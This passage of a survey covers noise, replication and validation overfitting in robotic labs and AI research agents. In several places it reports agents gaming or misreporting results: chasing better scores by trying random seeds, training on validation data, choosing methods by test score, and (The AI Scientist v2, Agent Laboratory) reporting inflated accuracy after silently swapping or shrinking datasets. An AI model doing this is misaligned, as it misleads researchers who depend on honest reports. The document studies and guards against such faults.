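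The mobile chemist's measurements had fairly low noise. Two samples in every batch were identical controls, and 82 of these controls averaged 670 micromoles of hydrogen per gram of catalyst per hour over the search, with a standard deviation of 61, or 9%. The winning mixture produced 6.3 times as much hydrogen as the controls, a difference too large for chance to explain, though chance may have exaggerated it.

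Burger and colleagues later tested the mixture by hand under a lamp that imitates sunlight and measured 5.6 times the output of a control. The winner's curse could explain the lower ratio, but so could other features of the test. The lamp was different, the manual control contained half as much of the additive L-cysteine as the robot's controls, and each solution was measured only once. Repeating the winning mixture in the robot's own apparatus would have been a cleaner test, but their supplement describes no such repeat. The robot did automatically retest every promising sample five times in a preliminary screen of additives.

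The colour-mixing robot in *Scalable Low-Cost Laboratory Automation* (2026) shows how noise can obscure which recipe is best. Among ten wells filled from one recipe, the median colour difference between two wells was 1.3 units, and the largest was 5.1. The robot then ran three searches of 21 to 24 trials each to match target colours, and its closest matches were 1.6, 3.3 and 3.5 units away. The match at 3.5 units used exactly the target's recipe, while the one at 3.3 used twice as much red as its target. Each of these results came from a single well, and the summary of the searches lists no repeats of the winning recipes.

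Researchers may repeat an experiment without reporting it. Xu and colleagues classify 28 automated workflows partly by how researchers confirmed the results, and they treat unreported capabilities as unrecorded rather than absent. They also distinguish repeat tests from tests by a different physical method, which can expose errors that a repeat would miss.

### Which results to retest

A laboratory need not repeat every experiment equally often. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (2025) found that a fixed number of repeats slowed the search early on, when large improvements are still easy to spot, but that more repeats were necessary near the end. *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (2023) considers cases where setting up a new condition costs more than repeating an existing one. Its method can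 also favour conditions whose results vary little, even if their average is slightly lower.

*Batched Bayesian Optimization for Drug Design in Noisy Environments* (Bellamy, Abdel Rehim and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a more selective policy in a simulated laboratory that tested compounds in batches of 100. When a compound that the model predicted to be active measured below the threshold, the laboratory retested it in the next batch in place of a new compound. At one high noise setting, about 40% of active compounds measured as inactive. One retest raises the share of active compounds that a perfect model could identify from 60% to 1 − 0.4² = 84%, and a second raises it to 94%.

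The gains from retesting depended on the noise in the data and the length of the search. Without noise, retests wasted experiments, so the search identified fewer active compounds. With noise, they made little difference in short searches but helped in longer ones, after most of the easily found compounds had been identified. Retests helped on simulated data and on many of 288 real drug datasets with added noise, but made almost no difference on two further datasets, where the search was still finding new active compounds when it ended.

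This policy gives disappointing results a second chance but does not recheck successful ones. An inactive compound whose activity the model overestimates can therefore pass by luck on the retest. Bellamy and colleagues' main score does not penalise such errors, because it counts only truly active compounds. A laboratory worried about exaggerated successes would have to retest them, as Eve does in its confirmation mode.

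### When another laboratory repeats the work

Repeats on the same machine reduce random error but leave systematic error untouched. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out the standard way to separate the two. A measurement is the sum of the general mean, an offset shared by all measurements in one laboratory, and a random error. If the offsets have variance σ_L² and the random errors σ_r², the reproducibility variance is

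σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r².

If the laboratories' offsets have a standard deviation of 3 and the random errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 16 repeats in one laboratory has a standard error of √(9 + 1/16) ≈ 3.0. Averaging one measurement from each of four laboratories lowers the standard error to √(10/4) ≈ 1.6, with a quarter as many measurements.

Automation most directly reduces random variation, but it doesn't always beat a careful person. *ALBATROSS* (2025) compared 40 battery cells built by a robot with 40 that a researcher built by hand. The handmade cells varied by only about 1%, and the robot's were about as consistent. *Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (2025) reports that a self-driving laboratory repeated its chosen synthesis, experiment 41, and got broadly the same result. The paper describes this as evidence of repeatability and leaves testing on different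 hardware for later work.

A calibration error can recur in every repeat of an experiment. If the instrument that measured hydrogen for the mobile chemist had read 10% too high throughout, every repeat would have been 10% too high. Comparing the winning mixture with a control on the same instrument would cancel that error, but not one that affected only the winning mixture. Very precise repeats can even make a small systematic error statistically significant.

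Some faults leave no obvious trace in the data. *AEGIS* (2026) warns that a step can fail without the robot reporting an error, and that the corrupted data then influence later experiments. Burger and colleagues found a possible example while testing how well their robot sealed vials. One of the 64 vials gave an off-scale oxygen reading, and its cap twisted easily by hand. If the leak had been smaller, its effect might have been mistaken for that of a poor recipe.

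Laboratories struggle to get matching results even when they plan for it. In UC Santa Barbara's *Catalysis Round Robin*, four laboratories tested the same rhodium catalyst under agreed protocols to produce data for AI models, but they measured different amounts of carbon monoxide and methane. Stanford University's *Study finds reproducibility is key to AI-driven science* (2026) reports that the researchers traced the inconsistency to their methods and wrote guidelines to reduce it. Drug data can differ far more. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026), measurements of identical compounds differed between laboratories by a median factor of 3.7, although these laboratories had not all used the same cells, timing or detection method.

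Robots can remove some of these differences if laboratories share complete instructions as code. The Cronin Group at the University of Glasgow reports using its chemical programming language, χDL, to transfer three synthesis projects between different robots and laboratories, including across national borders. Montoya-Gonzalez, González-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-laboratory validation of machine learning models for copper nanocluster synthesis*, ran remotely programmed syntheses at two independent facilities, with several liquid-handling robots and spectrometers. This design can show whether a model has learned chemistry or the peculiarities of one machine. But shared code does not standardise everything. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries* notes that enzymes, reaction conditions and equipment calibration still affect results in automated biology facilities. A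 mistake in the shared code may also give all the laboratories the same wrong result.

Laboratories can also work together without checking one another. *LAP* (2026) describes a single AI-managed search for laser materials across Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. The search tested more than 1,000 candidates and identified 21 top performers. Dividing the work makes such a search faster, but the search tests reproducibility only if more than one site makes and measures the same material.

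## Machine-learning agents that tune against a validation score

In machine learning, an experiment can be as short as a five-minute training run. An AI agent can run hundreds of them in a few days, choosing each one based on the last result. A robot chemist takes a fresh measurement for every mixture, but the agent usually scores every method on the same validation set, a fixed collection of examples that the models do not train on. A method can therefore get the best score because it happens to suit those examples.

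### The autoresearch loop

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an AI agent the code for training a small language model and lets it experiment overnight. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model and the training procedure. It may not edit a second file, which prepares the data and computes the score. A person writes the agent's instructions in a third file.

In each round, the agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts the validation text. The score is in bits per byte, and lower is better. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change. The agent completes about 12 rounds an hour, or 100 a night. Researchers call this kind of search hill-climbing.

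*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that one agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. Some critics said he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods for tuning models automatically. He replied that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments.

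Luck alone would produce some apparent improvements. Suppose none of the 700 changes made any difference and scores varied only at random. The first change would beat the original code with probability 1/2, the second would set a new record with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of kept changes would be 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about six. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all 20, though it may explain some. The test on the larger model was a fresh check of the 20 changes together, so it doesn't show that each one helps.

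The validation set is probably too large to be the main source of luck in the scores. It contains about 21 million tokens, or word fragments, according to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a course page. Random differences between training runs are harder to remove because a larger validation set does not reduce them. An agent can improve its score just by trying different random seeds, the numbers that determine those differences, as some of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did.

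Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, adapted the loop to robot navigation and made the agents record a prediction before each run. About three quarters of the predictions failed. Their agents first run an experiment with one seed and add two more if the result looks promising. This saves computing time, but only the two later runs give an unbiased estimate, because the agents repeat an experiment only when its first result looks good.

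### How a reused validation set leaks information

Suppose an agent has to answer yes/no questions whose answers are random. It writes 500 rules that guess at random and scores each one on the same 1,000 validation questions. The best rule will score about 55%, another case of the winner's curse.

The agent can do much better by combining the rules. It reverses every rule that scored below 50% and then lets all 500 vote on each question. Every score contains a little information about the 1,000 answers, and the vote adds it up. With k rules and n questions, the vote's expected validation accuracy is about

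Φ(√(2k / πn)),

where Φ is the area under the bell curve, as before. Here this comes to 71%. On new questions, the vote is still right only half the time.

A Bonferroni correction for 501 tests would not catch this, because 71% is more than 13 standard errors above 50%. The correction would have to cover every vote the agent might have formed after seeing different scores, and there are 2⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose which rules to reverse. Forking paths raise the same problem, because a correction must also cover the tests a researcher would have run on other data.

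Limiting the feedback limits the number of possible outcomes. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a rule based on the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. The agent learns only whether each new model beats the best so far. If the feedback can lead to at most M different models, then with probability 1 − δ, the validation accuracy of every one of them is within

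√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true accuracy. With 5,000 validation examples and at most 50 models and seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. Nearly 14 million different sequences of feedback could lead to that seventh improvement, but the margin only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of M.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed an algorithm that answers many questions about one held-out set without giving much of it away. The analyst has free use of a training set but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm, called Thresholdout. It handles each model or hypothesis as follows:

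1. It computes the score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, after adding a little random noise to the comparison.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training score.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

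In the example of the 500 random rules, suppose the training set also has 1,000 questions and the threshold is 8 points. For nearly every rule, the training and held-out scores differ by less than that, so the agent receives training scores and builds its vote from them. The vote scores about 71% on the training set and 50% on the held-out set. This difference exceeds the threshold, so the algorithm returns a score near 50%, which shows that the vote is worthless.

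The noise prevents the analyst from working out individual answers by asking many nearly identical questions. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting how much a published result can depend on any one person's record. Because only overfitted answers use up the budget, the held-out set can serve for far more questions than it has examples, as long as few of the questions expose overfitting. But the algorithm can miss overfitting smaller than the threshold, and the noise makes small improvements hard to detect unless the held-out set is large. The algorithm also gives no protection if an agent can open the held-out data file.

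### Less overfitting than expected

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years without such protection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined the effect of this reuse by building new test sets for two heavily used image collections, following the original procedures. Accuracy on the new ImageNet set was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, the latest models' gains should have shrunk or vanished on the new images, so it is more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

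Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants see their scores on a public leaderboard while they work, but a separate test set decides the final ranking. The public and final scores mostly agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that competing models make similar predictions. On 10,000 test examples, the difference in score between two models with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors has a standard error of 0.57 points. If the models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on only 2% of the examples, the standard error falls to 0.14 points, so a search can gain much less from luck. Another explanation is that successful methods are simple. A researcher may look at thousands of scores and still choose a short list of familiar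 options, which cannot contain much information about individual test examples.

Bertran and colleagues tested the second explanation on AI agents. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus worked on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, for up to several hundred rounds each. Their validation scores stayed close to their scores on data they never saw. Another model compressed each successful method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, and a new agent rebuilt the method from that prompt and the training data. The rebuilt method scored within 5% of the original, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points in the searches. Agents that received only the Ladder's one-bit feedback did as well as those that saw full scores.

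The researchers then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score, whatever it took. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points in these searches, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. In all 38 cases, a fresh agent with a short description of the method failed to reproduce the advantage. It also failed in six of the other 64 cases, so the check gives some false alarms.

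These results are reassuring about agents that receive only scores and have large validation sets. The smallest validation sets in the ordinary searches had 5,000 examples.

### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

MLE-bench tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of attempts that earned a medal on an easier part of the benchmark from 39.6% to 47.7%. They also found a gap between validation and test performance. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) recounts that choosing each final submission by its test score instead of its validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

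That gap overstates the possible gain from better validation. Picking the submission with the best test score partly selects for luck on the test set, so even perfect knowledge of the models' true quality would not produce that medal rate.

The earlier agents split the data and computed their validation scores themselves, so a candidate could win through a lucky split, and in one case a bug gave a perfect score regardless of the data. AIRA2 takes both tasks out of the agents' control. It uses one fixed split of the labelled data, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the final submission. The agents never see the labels in the last two parts. A separate program runs each candidate and returns only its score on the part that guides the search.

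Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared this protocol with self-reported scores on 30 competitions. Percentile rank here means where the agent would have placed on the Kaggle leaderboard.

| Scoring | Percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden and external | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Computed by the agents | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Two more days of search brought no improvement with self-reported scores, but performance kept rising with the hidden protocol. Under that protocol, choosing the final submission on the search data worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%. If the agents had been overfitting to the search data, choosing on the untouched data should have worked clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent scoring caused most of the earlier decline, though they expect that overfitting could become a problem in longer searches.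 The comparison changes several things at once, so it can't show how much each safeguard contributed.

### Small validation sets

Many agents now improve prompts or other instructions instead of training models, and often score these instructions on far fewer examples. If a system's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.6 points on 5,000 examples, 2.5 points on 256 and 10 points on 16.

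Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 examples. The researchers also scored the results on 600 examples that the loop never used. In a preregistered study with small Qwen models, the final scores on the fixed set were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 examples, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

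Most proposals after the first round made the instructions worse, which aggravates the winner's curse. A change that is truly worse than the current instructions by one standard error of the measured difference still has a 16% chance of looking better. When it does, the measured difference exceeds the true one by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the loop records a gain of about half a standard error and keeps a harmful change.

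An incumbent whose recorded score is too high by luck can also be harder to replace. If the score is 10 points too high, the next candidate has to make up those 10 points unless it is lucky on the same examples. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It makes later mistakes rarer but may also block real improvements, and we can't tell from their data how much harm it does.

The overstatement was largest relative to the real gain when little was left to improve. Hu and Tang restarted the loop with a newer model and instructions that already worked well, and also tested GEPA, a widely used program for optimising prompts. TREC involves sorting questions into categories, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

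| Search | Validation examples | Gain on those examples | Gain on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop from good instructions, TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop from good instructions, TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| GEPA from basic instructions, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA from basic instructions, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GEPA from its own best program, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |

Hu and Tang tried several rules that require stronger evidence before accepting a change, and none reliably produced better instructions by the end of a run. On TREC, the worst was a significance test at the 5% level, with final gains 7 to 12 points smaller than from simply keeping any change that scored better. The test blocked some bad changes but also many good ones.

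Checking the outcome worked better and took fewer evaluations. The researchers scored the starting and current instructions on 64 fresh examples, which took a tenth as many evaluations as a 16-example search. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still too imprecise to confirm a gain of a few points, which they estimate would take a few hundred examples.

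### Evidence-Gated Research

A single check at the end tests the whole search but doesn't show which changes helped. Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, proposes a way to test every change before it replaces the current version. This is difficult because each accepted change affects what the agent proposes next, so nobody can list the hypotheses in advance.

The agent uses exploratory data to choose a candidate, then freezes it. The procedure collects evidence comparing the candidate with the incumbent only after the freeze. If the agent changes anything that could affect the result, such as the prompt or the model's weights, the altered version counts as a new candidate and needs new evidence.

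The researcher also names in advance the environments in which a change must help, for example clean images and blurred ones. In each environment, the procedure builds an e-value, which is the payout of a bet against the claim that the candidate brings no worthwhile gain. Each new comparison multiplies the payout by

1 + λY,

where Y is the candidate's advantage beyond a minimum worthwhile gain, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and λ is the share of the money at stake. If there is no worthwhile gain, Y averages zero or less, so the bet is fair or unfavourable. Guo averages the payouts over several values of λ fixed beforehand.

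The candidate's overall e-value is the smallest of the e-values from the separate environments. This is a valid e-value for the claim that the candidate fails in at least one environment. If it does fail in one, that environment's e-value averages at most 1, and the smallest e-value is never larger, so it also averages at most 1. This holds even if the environments are not independent. However, one environment with slow or noisy evidence can delay a good change.

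The last step is a threshold for the whole stream of candidates. Requiring an e-value of 20 limits false acceptances to 5% for a single candidate, but not for a long stream. In Guo's simulation of 500 useless candidates, reusing the same test without a correction led to at least one false acceptance 99.9% of the time. An existing method called e-LOND instead requires candidate number t to reach

1 / [α γₜ (R + 1)],

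where α is the permitted false discovery rate, R is the number of changes accepted so far, and the γₜ are shares of the error allowance that add up to at most 1. With α at 10% and equal shares for 20 candidates, the threshold is 200 at first, 100 after one acceptance and 40 after four. The threshold can fall because the method limits the false *share* of accepted changes, and more acceptances leave room for more errors. Guo's own shares favour early candidates. At the same α, the threshold starts at about 15 and reaches about 1,760 by the tenth candidate if the agent has accepted nothing.

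Guo simulated 5,000 searches, each with 20 candidate changes and two environments, development and audit. Some changes improved both scores, while others raised the development score but lowered the audit score. Guo counted an acceptance as false if the change did not bring a worthwhile gain in both environments.

| Rule for accepting a change | False discovery rate | Power | Final audit score |
|---|---|---|---|
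| Development average | 62.4% | 91% | 0.493 |
| Development e-values with e-LOND | 62.1% | 46% | 0.489 |
| Average evidence from both environments | 3.4% | 87% | 0.705 |
| Full procedure, most powerful version | 0% | 25% | 0.657 |

The first two rows have almost the same false discovery rate, although only one corrects for the stream of tests. The correction worked as intended, but it limited only false claims about the development environment. Guo's formula gives the starting model an audit score of about 0.55, so both searches lowered the audit score.

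The full procedure made no false acceptances in any of the 5,000 searches, but it accepted only a quarter of the good changes it tested. The simple average over both environments accepted 87% of them and ended with a better model. The average's low error rate has no general guarantee, though, and might not hold in a search with fewer real improvements. As in Hu and Tang's experiments, stricter acceptance did not lead to a better final result. The full procedure is therefore more useful to someone who wants to claim that each accepted change works than to someone who only wants a good model and can test it at the end.

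Another simulation shows why the candidate has to stay frozen. Guo created candidates with no worthwhile gain in the audit environment and required an e-value of 20 to accept one.

| How the agent chose among 64 variants | False acceptances |
|---|---|
| By exploratory data, before seeing the decision evidence | 0.05% |
| By the decision evidence, which then also counted as proof | 3.80% |
| By the decision evidence, followed by a test on fresh evidence | 0.06% |

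The rate in the middle row is 73 times as high as in the first. It is still below 5%, the most that a valid e-value test would allow at this threshold, because the test was already very conservative. But the rate grew roughly in proportion to the number of variants, so fewer than 100 variants would have been enough to push it past 5%. The agent in the last row used the evidence just as freely to choose its candidate, but it was no less reliable because it did not count that evidence again.

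Testing the environments one after another, and stopping when a candidate fails in one, used 56% less evidence in a replay of 600 comparisons without losing power. The choice of stream correction also affects how many good candidates are found. In streams of 500 candidates, of which 5% were good, e-LOND found 62% of the good ones and a newer method, e-LORD, found 89%. The false discovery rate was below 0.1% for both.

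The guarantee also requires each piece of evidence to be new. When Guo treated closely related observations as separate, a useless candidate passed 73% of the time, compared with 1.3% when each related group counted as one. This error could occur when several questions are about the same document. Guo has tested the procedure only in simulations and on small neural networks, not with a language-model agent proposing the changes.

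### How efficiently AI now chooses experiments

AI systems have become very good at choosing what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this ability separately from programming skill. The model under test proposes experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, each limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

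Their main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

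The model receives only validation scores during the search, but its result is the score of one chosen submission on a hidden test set, so these scores are not simply the product of tuning to a validation set. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for cheating and discarded submissions that broke the rules, most often by training on the validation data.

A good test score shows that the final method works on that task, but not that the agent drew the right conclusions along the way. If an agent adopts one useful change and two useless ones, the submission may score as well as it would with the useful change alone, but a report that all three helped would be mostly wrong.

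The transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed suggest that this is a real weakness. In them, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. *rTaste* (2026), a related benchmark, cites research in which AI agents were weak at judging when they had enough evidence.

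TasteVal doesn't penalise this habit much, because its designers chose tasks with fast scoring and little noise. In a noisier field, the winner's curse would make the best of 20 useless changes look better than it is, as it did with the best of the 20 useless treatments. Repeating the winning experiment would guard against this and add only 5% to the number of runs.

Jaffe and Sherburn also removed the validation set and the scoring program from four tasks, since researchers often have to devise their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06, though with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own evaluation sets in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took its sets from its training data, and these often predicted the test score poorly.

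## AI scientists that choose their own hypotheses

The agents in TasteVal worked towards a score that someone else had chosen. Some newer systems receive only a dataset and choose their own hypotheses. They need their own measure of which hypotheses are worth pursuing, and that measure affects which errors end up in their findings.

### Searching for surprise

AutoDiscovery, a program from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, looks for results that a language model did not expect. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe how the model proposes an analysis and a hypothesis about its outcome, writes and runs the code, and interprets the result. In their tests, each run ended after 500 hypotheses.

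To measure the model's belief in a hypothesis, the program asks it 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. It does this once with only the hypothesis in the prompt, and again with the results of the experiment added. If the model answers yes k times before and m times after, its belief is

before: (1 + k) / 32,

after: (1 + k + m) / 62.

These are the means of two Beta distributions, the kind Thompson sampling uses. The program counts a surprise if the belief crosses 0.5, or moves to or from exactly 0.5.

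The hypotheses form a tree. Each new one is a follow-up that the model writes after reading all the experiments on its branch. A surprise earns a reward of 1 and any other result earns 0. At each fork, the program compares the existing branches by

s/n + C √(2 log N / n),

where s is the number of surprises in the branch's n tests, N is the number of tests under the parent, and C sets how much the search explores. This is the upper-confidence-bound rule for bandits. Suppose one branch has produced four surprises in ten tests and another has produced one in five. With C = 1 the scores are 1.14 and 1.24, so the program explores the less tested branch. With C = 0.5 they are 0.77 and 0.72, and it returns to the branch that has already paid off.

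Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) gives an example from a breast-cancer dataset. The program found that patients with mutations in the gene PIK3CA had mutations in another gene, TP53, less often than expected by chance. The model's belief in this hypothesis rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The program flagged the result as a surprise and then tested related hypotheses. The oncologists working with Ai2 found the signal striking.

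This is less impressive than it sounds, because under the published rule a belief that starts at exactly 0.50 counts as a surprise if it moves at all, in either direction. The published formula also can't produce a rise to 0.82. If 15 of the first 30 answers are yes, even 30 more yeses raise the belief only to 46/62, or 0.74, so the hosted version evidently gives new results more weight.

The shift in belief also does not explain why the pattern exists. TP53 mutations are common in some subtypes of breast cancer and PIK3CA mutations in others, so a dataset that mixes subtypes can show this pattern even if the two mutations have no effect on each other.

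### Why surprises are often flukes

If a model's predictions are reasonably accurate, a result that contradicts them is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with them. Suppose a model predicts that 100 hypotheses are true and another 100 are false, and it is right about 90 in each group. If each test has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, about 56% of the unexpected results will be wrong on average, compared with about 2% of the expected ones.

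| Model's expectation | Test result | Number of results | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Positive | 72.5 | 0.7% |
| True | Negative (surprise) | 27.5 | 65% |
| False | Positive (surprise) | 12.5 | 36% |
| False | Negative | 87.5 | 2.3% |

If every unexpected result counts as a surprise, 56% of the surprises are wrong, compared with 1.6% of the other results. Most of the wrong surprises are real effects that the test missed. This matters for AutoDiscovery because more of its surprises moved the model's belief from "supported" to "unsupported" than the reverse. A reader who takes "unsupported in this dataset" to mean "false" will often be wrong.

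A careful Bayesian would avoid some of these surprises. If a hypothesis has a 90% chance of being true, a negative result lowers that chance only to 65%, so the belief should not cross 0.5. AutoDiscovery's formula offers less protection because it counts 30 answers about one experiment as 30 separate pieces of evidence. If all 30 answers after the experiment contradict the hypothesis, the belief falls to 0.5 or below, however strong it was before. A single p-value that is high or low by chance can be enough to cause this.

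The tree search can then produce several findings from one fluke. Follow-up hypotheses use the same rows of data, so a chance pattern among all patients will often reappear among the older ones. When the program measures the model's belief before a test, it supplies only the hypothesis and not the earlier results on that branch, so a variation on the same fluke can count as surprising again and earn another reward. The program merges duplicate hypotheses only after the search ends. Its instructions also encourage the model to create new variables, analyse subsets of the data and use complex statistical tests, all of which add forking paths.

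### Surprise and truth

Agarwal and colleagues evaluated AutoDiscovery mainly by how many surprises it found. On 21 datasets from biology, economics and other fields, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods with the same budget, and it did best on 17 of the datasets.

They also recruited people with a master's degree or doctorate in science, technology or mathematics to judge hypotheses from four datasets. About 67% of the surprises from AutoDiscovery's search also surprised the judges. When the search instead maximised the model's ratings of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was, the figure was 11% to 21%. The judges stated how strongly they believed each hypothesis and whether it was useful or interesting, but nobody tested the hypotheses on new data.

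In a more direct check of the evidence's quality, annotators examined 175 experiments on one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid and faithfully carried out. That rate reveals little about how many findings are true, because even faultless tests of 500 false hypotheses would produce about 25 false positives at the 5% significance level.

The published search does not adjust for the number of hypotheses tested. One example output appears to correct several p-values within a single experiment, but that correction doesn't account for the other 499 experiments. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the system can produce spurious findings without human oversight.

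Ai2 presents the output as possible research directions, which is a more modest claim. By late May 2026, users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses. Some of the social-science findings appeared in a peer-reviewed paper after independent verification, but Ai2 does not say how many findings failed such a check.

Testers can directly check whether an AI scientist's findings are true by having it study an artificial world whose rules they know. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, did this at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Their system, Albert, used simulated instruments in five worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, it found at most three of the five with either GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

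The scoring rewards true discoveries but does not penalise false ones. A system that reports three real laws and two invented ones gets the same score as one that reports only the three real ones. Rowstron and Chadha also ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run, which inflates the score.

Their second test guards better against flukes. Albert had to find a good mixture of 40 ingredients from noisy measurements, but the final score used the mixture's true quality, so a lucky measurement could not inflate it.

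### Selective reporting

Other AI scientists write complete research papers, so they can also mislead readers by reporting only their best attempts. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for this kind of selective reporting. The researchers invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training, in which the systems had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

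Both systems try several approaches and use a language model to decide which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects and picked five candidate approaches from each, whose training, validation and test scores all ranked them in the same order. They then made a second version of each set with the test scores reversed, so the best candidate in training and validation had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both versions. Each system made 200 choices per version.

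| Candidate's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

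Both systems used test scores when choosing a method, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them heavily. This exposes the reported test score to the winner's curse, although it can be reasonable to avoid a method that does well in validation and badly on the test, because the method may have a real fault.

The experiment does not show how much this inflates published results. If five equally good methods had an accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the highest score would be about 0.5 percentage points too high on a test set of 10,000 examples, the size Luo and colleagues used. On 1,000 examples, it would be about 1.5 points too high.

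Swapping the data caused a larger distortion. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues assigned wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a legitimate method could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test set, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. In these runs it had used a subset of the data or made up an easier dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar undisclosed changes in two of its 20 runs.

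The systems also chose benchmarks in questionable ways. Given a list of 20 benchmarks, Agent Laboratory picked the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47% of the time when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18% when it could not.

Readers of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing the faults. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor 200 projects for each of four faults. Half the projects in each set contained the fault, which the researchers had planted in some cases.

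| What the auditor saw | Correct verdicts, all faults | Faults detected | Sound projects wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts, selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% | 54% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% | 70% |

Given only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance. Adding logs and code helped considerably, but even then, if one paper in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the papers the auditor flagged would be faulty. Its verdicts are therefore more useful for deciding which papers a person should check than for rejecting papers.

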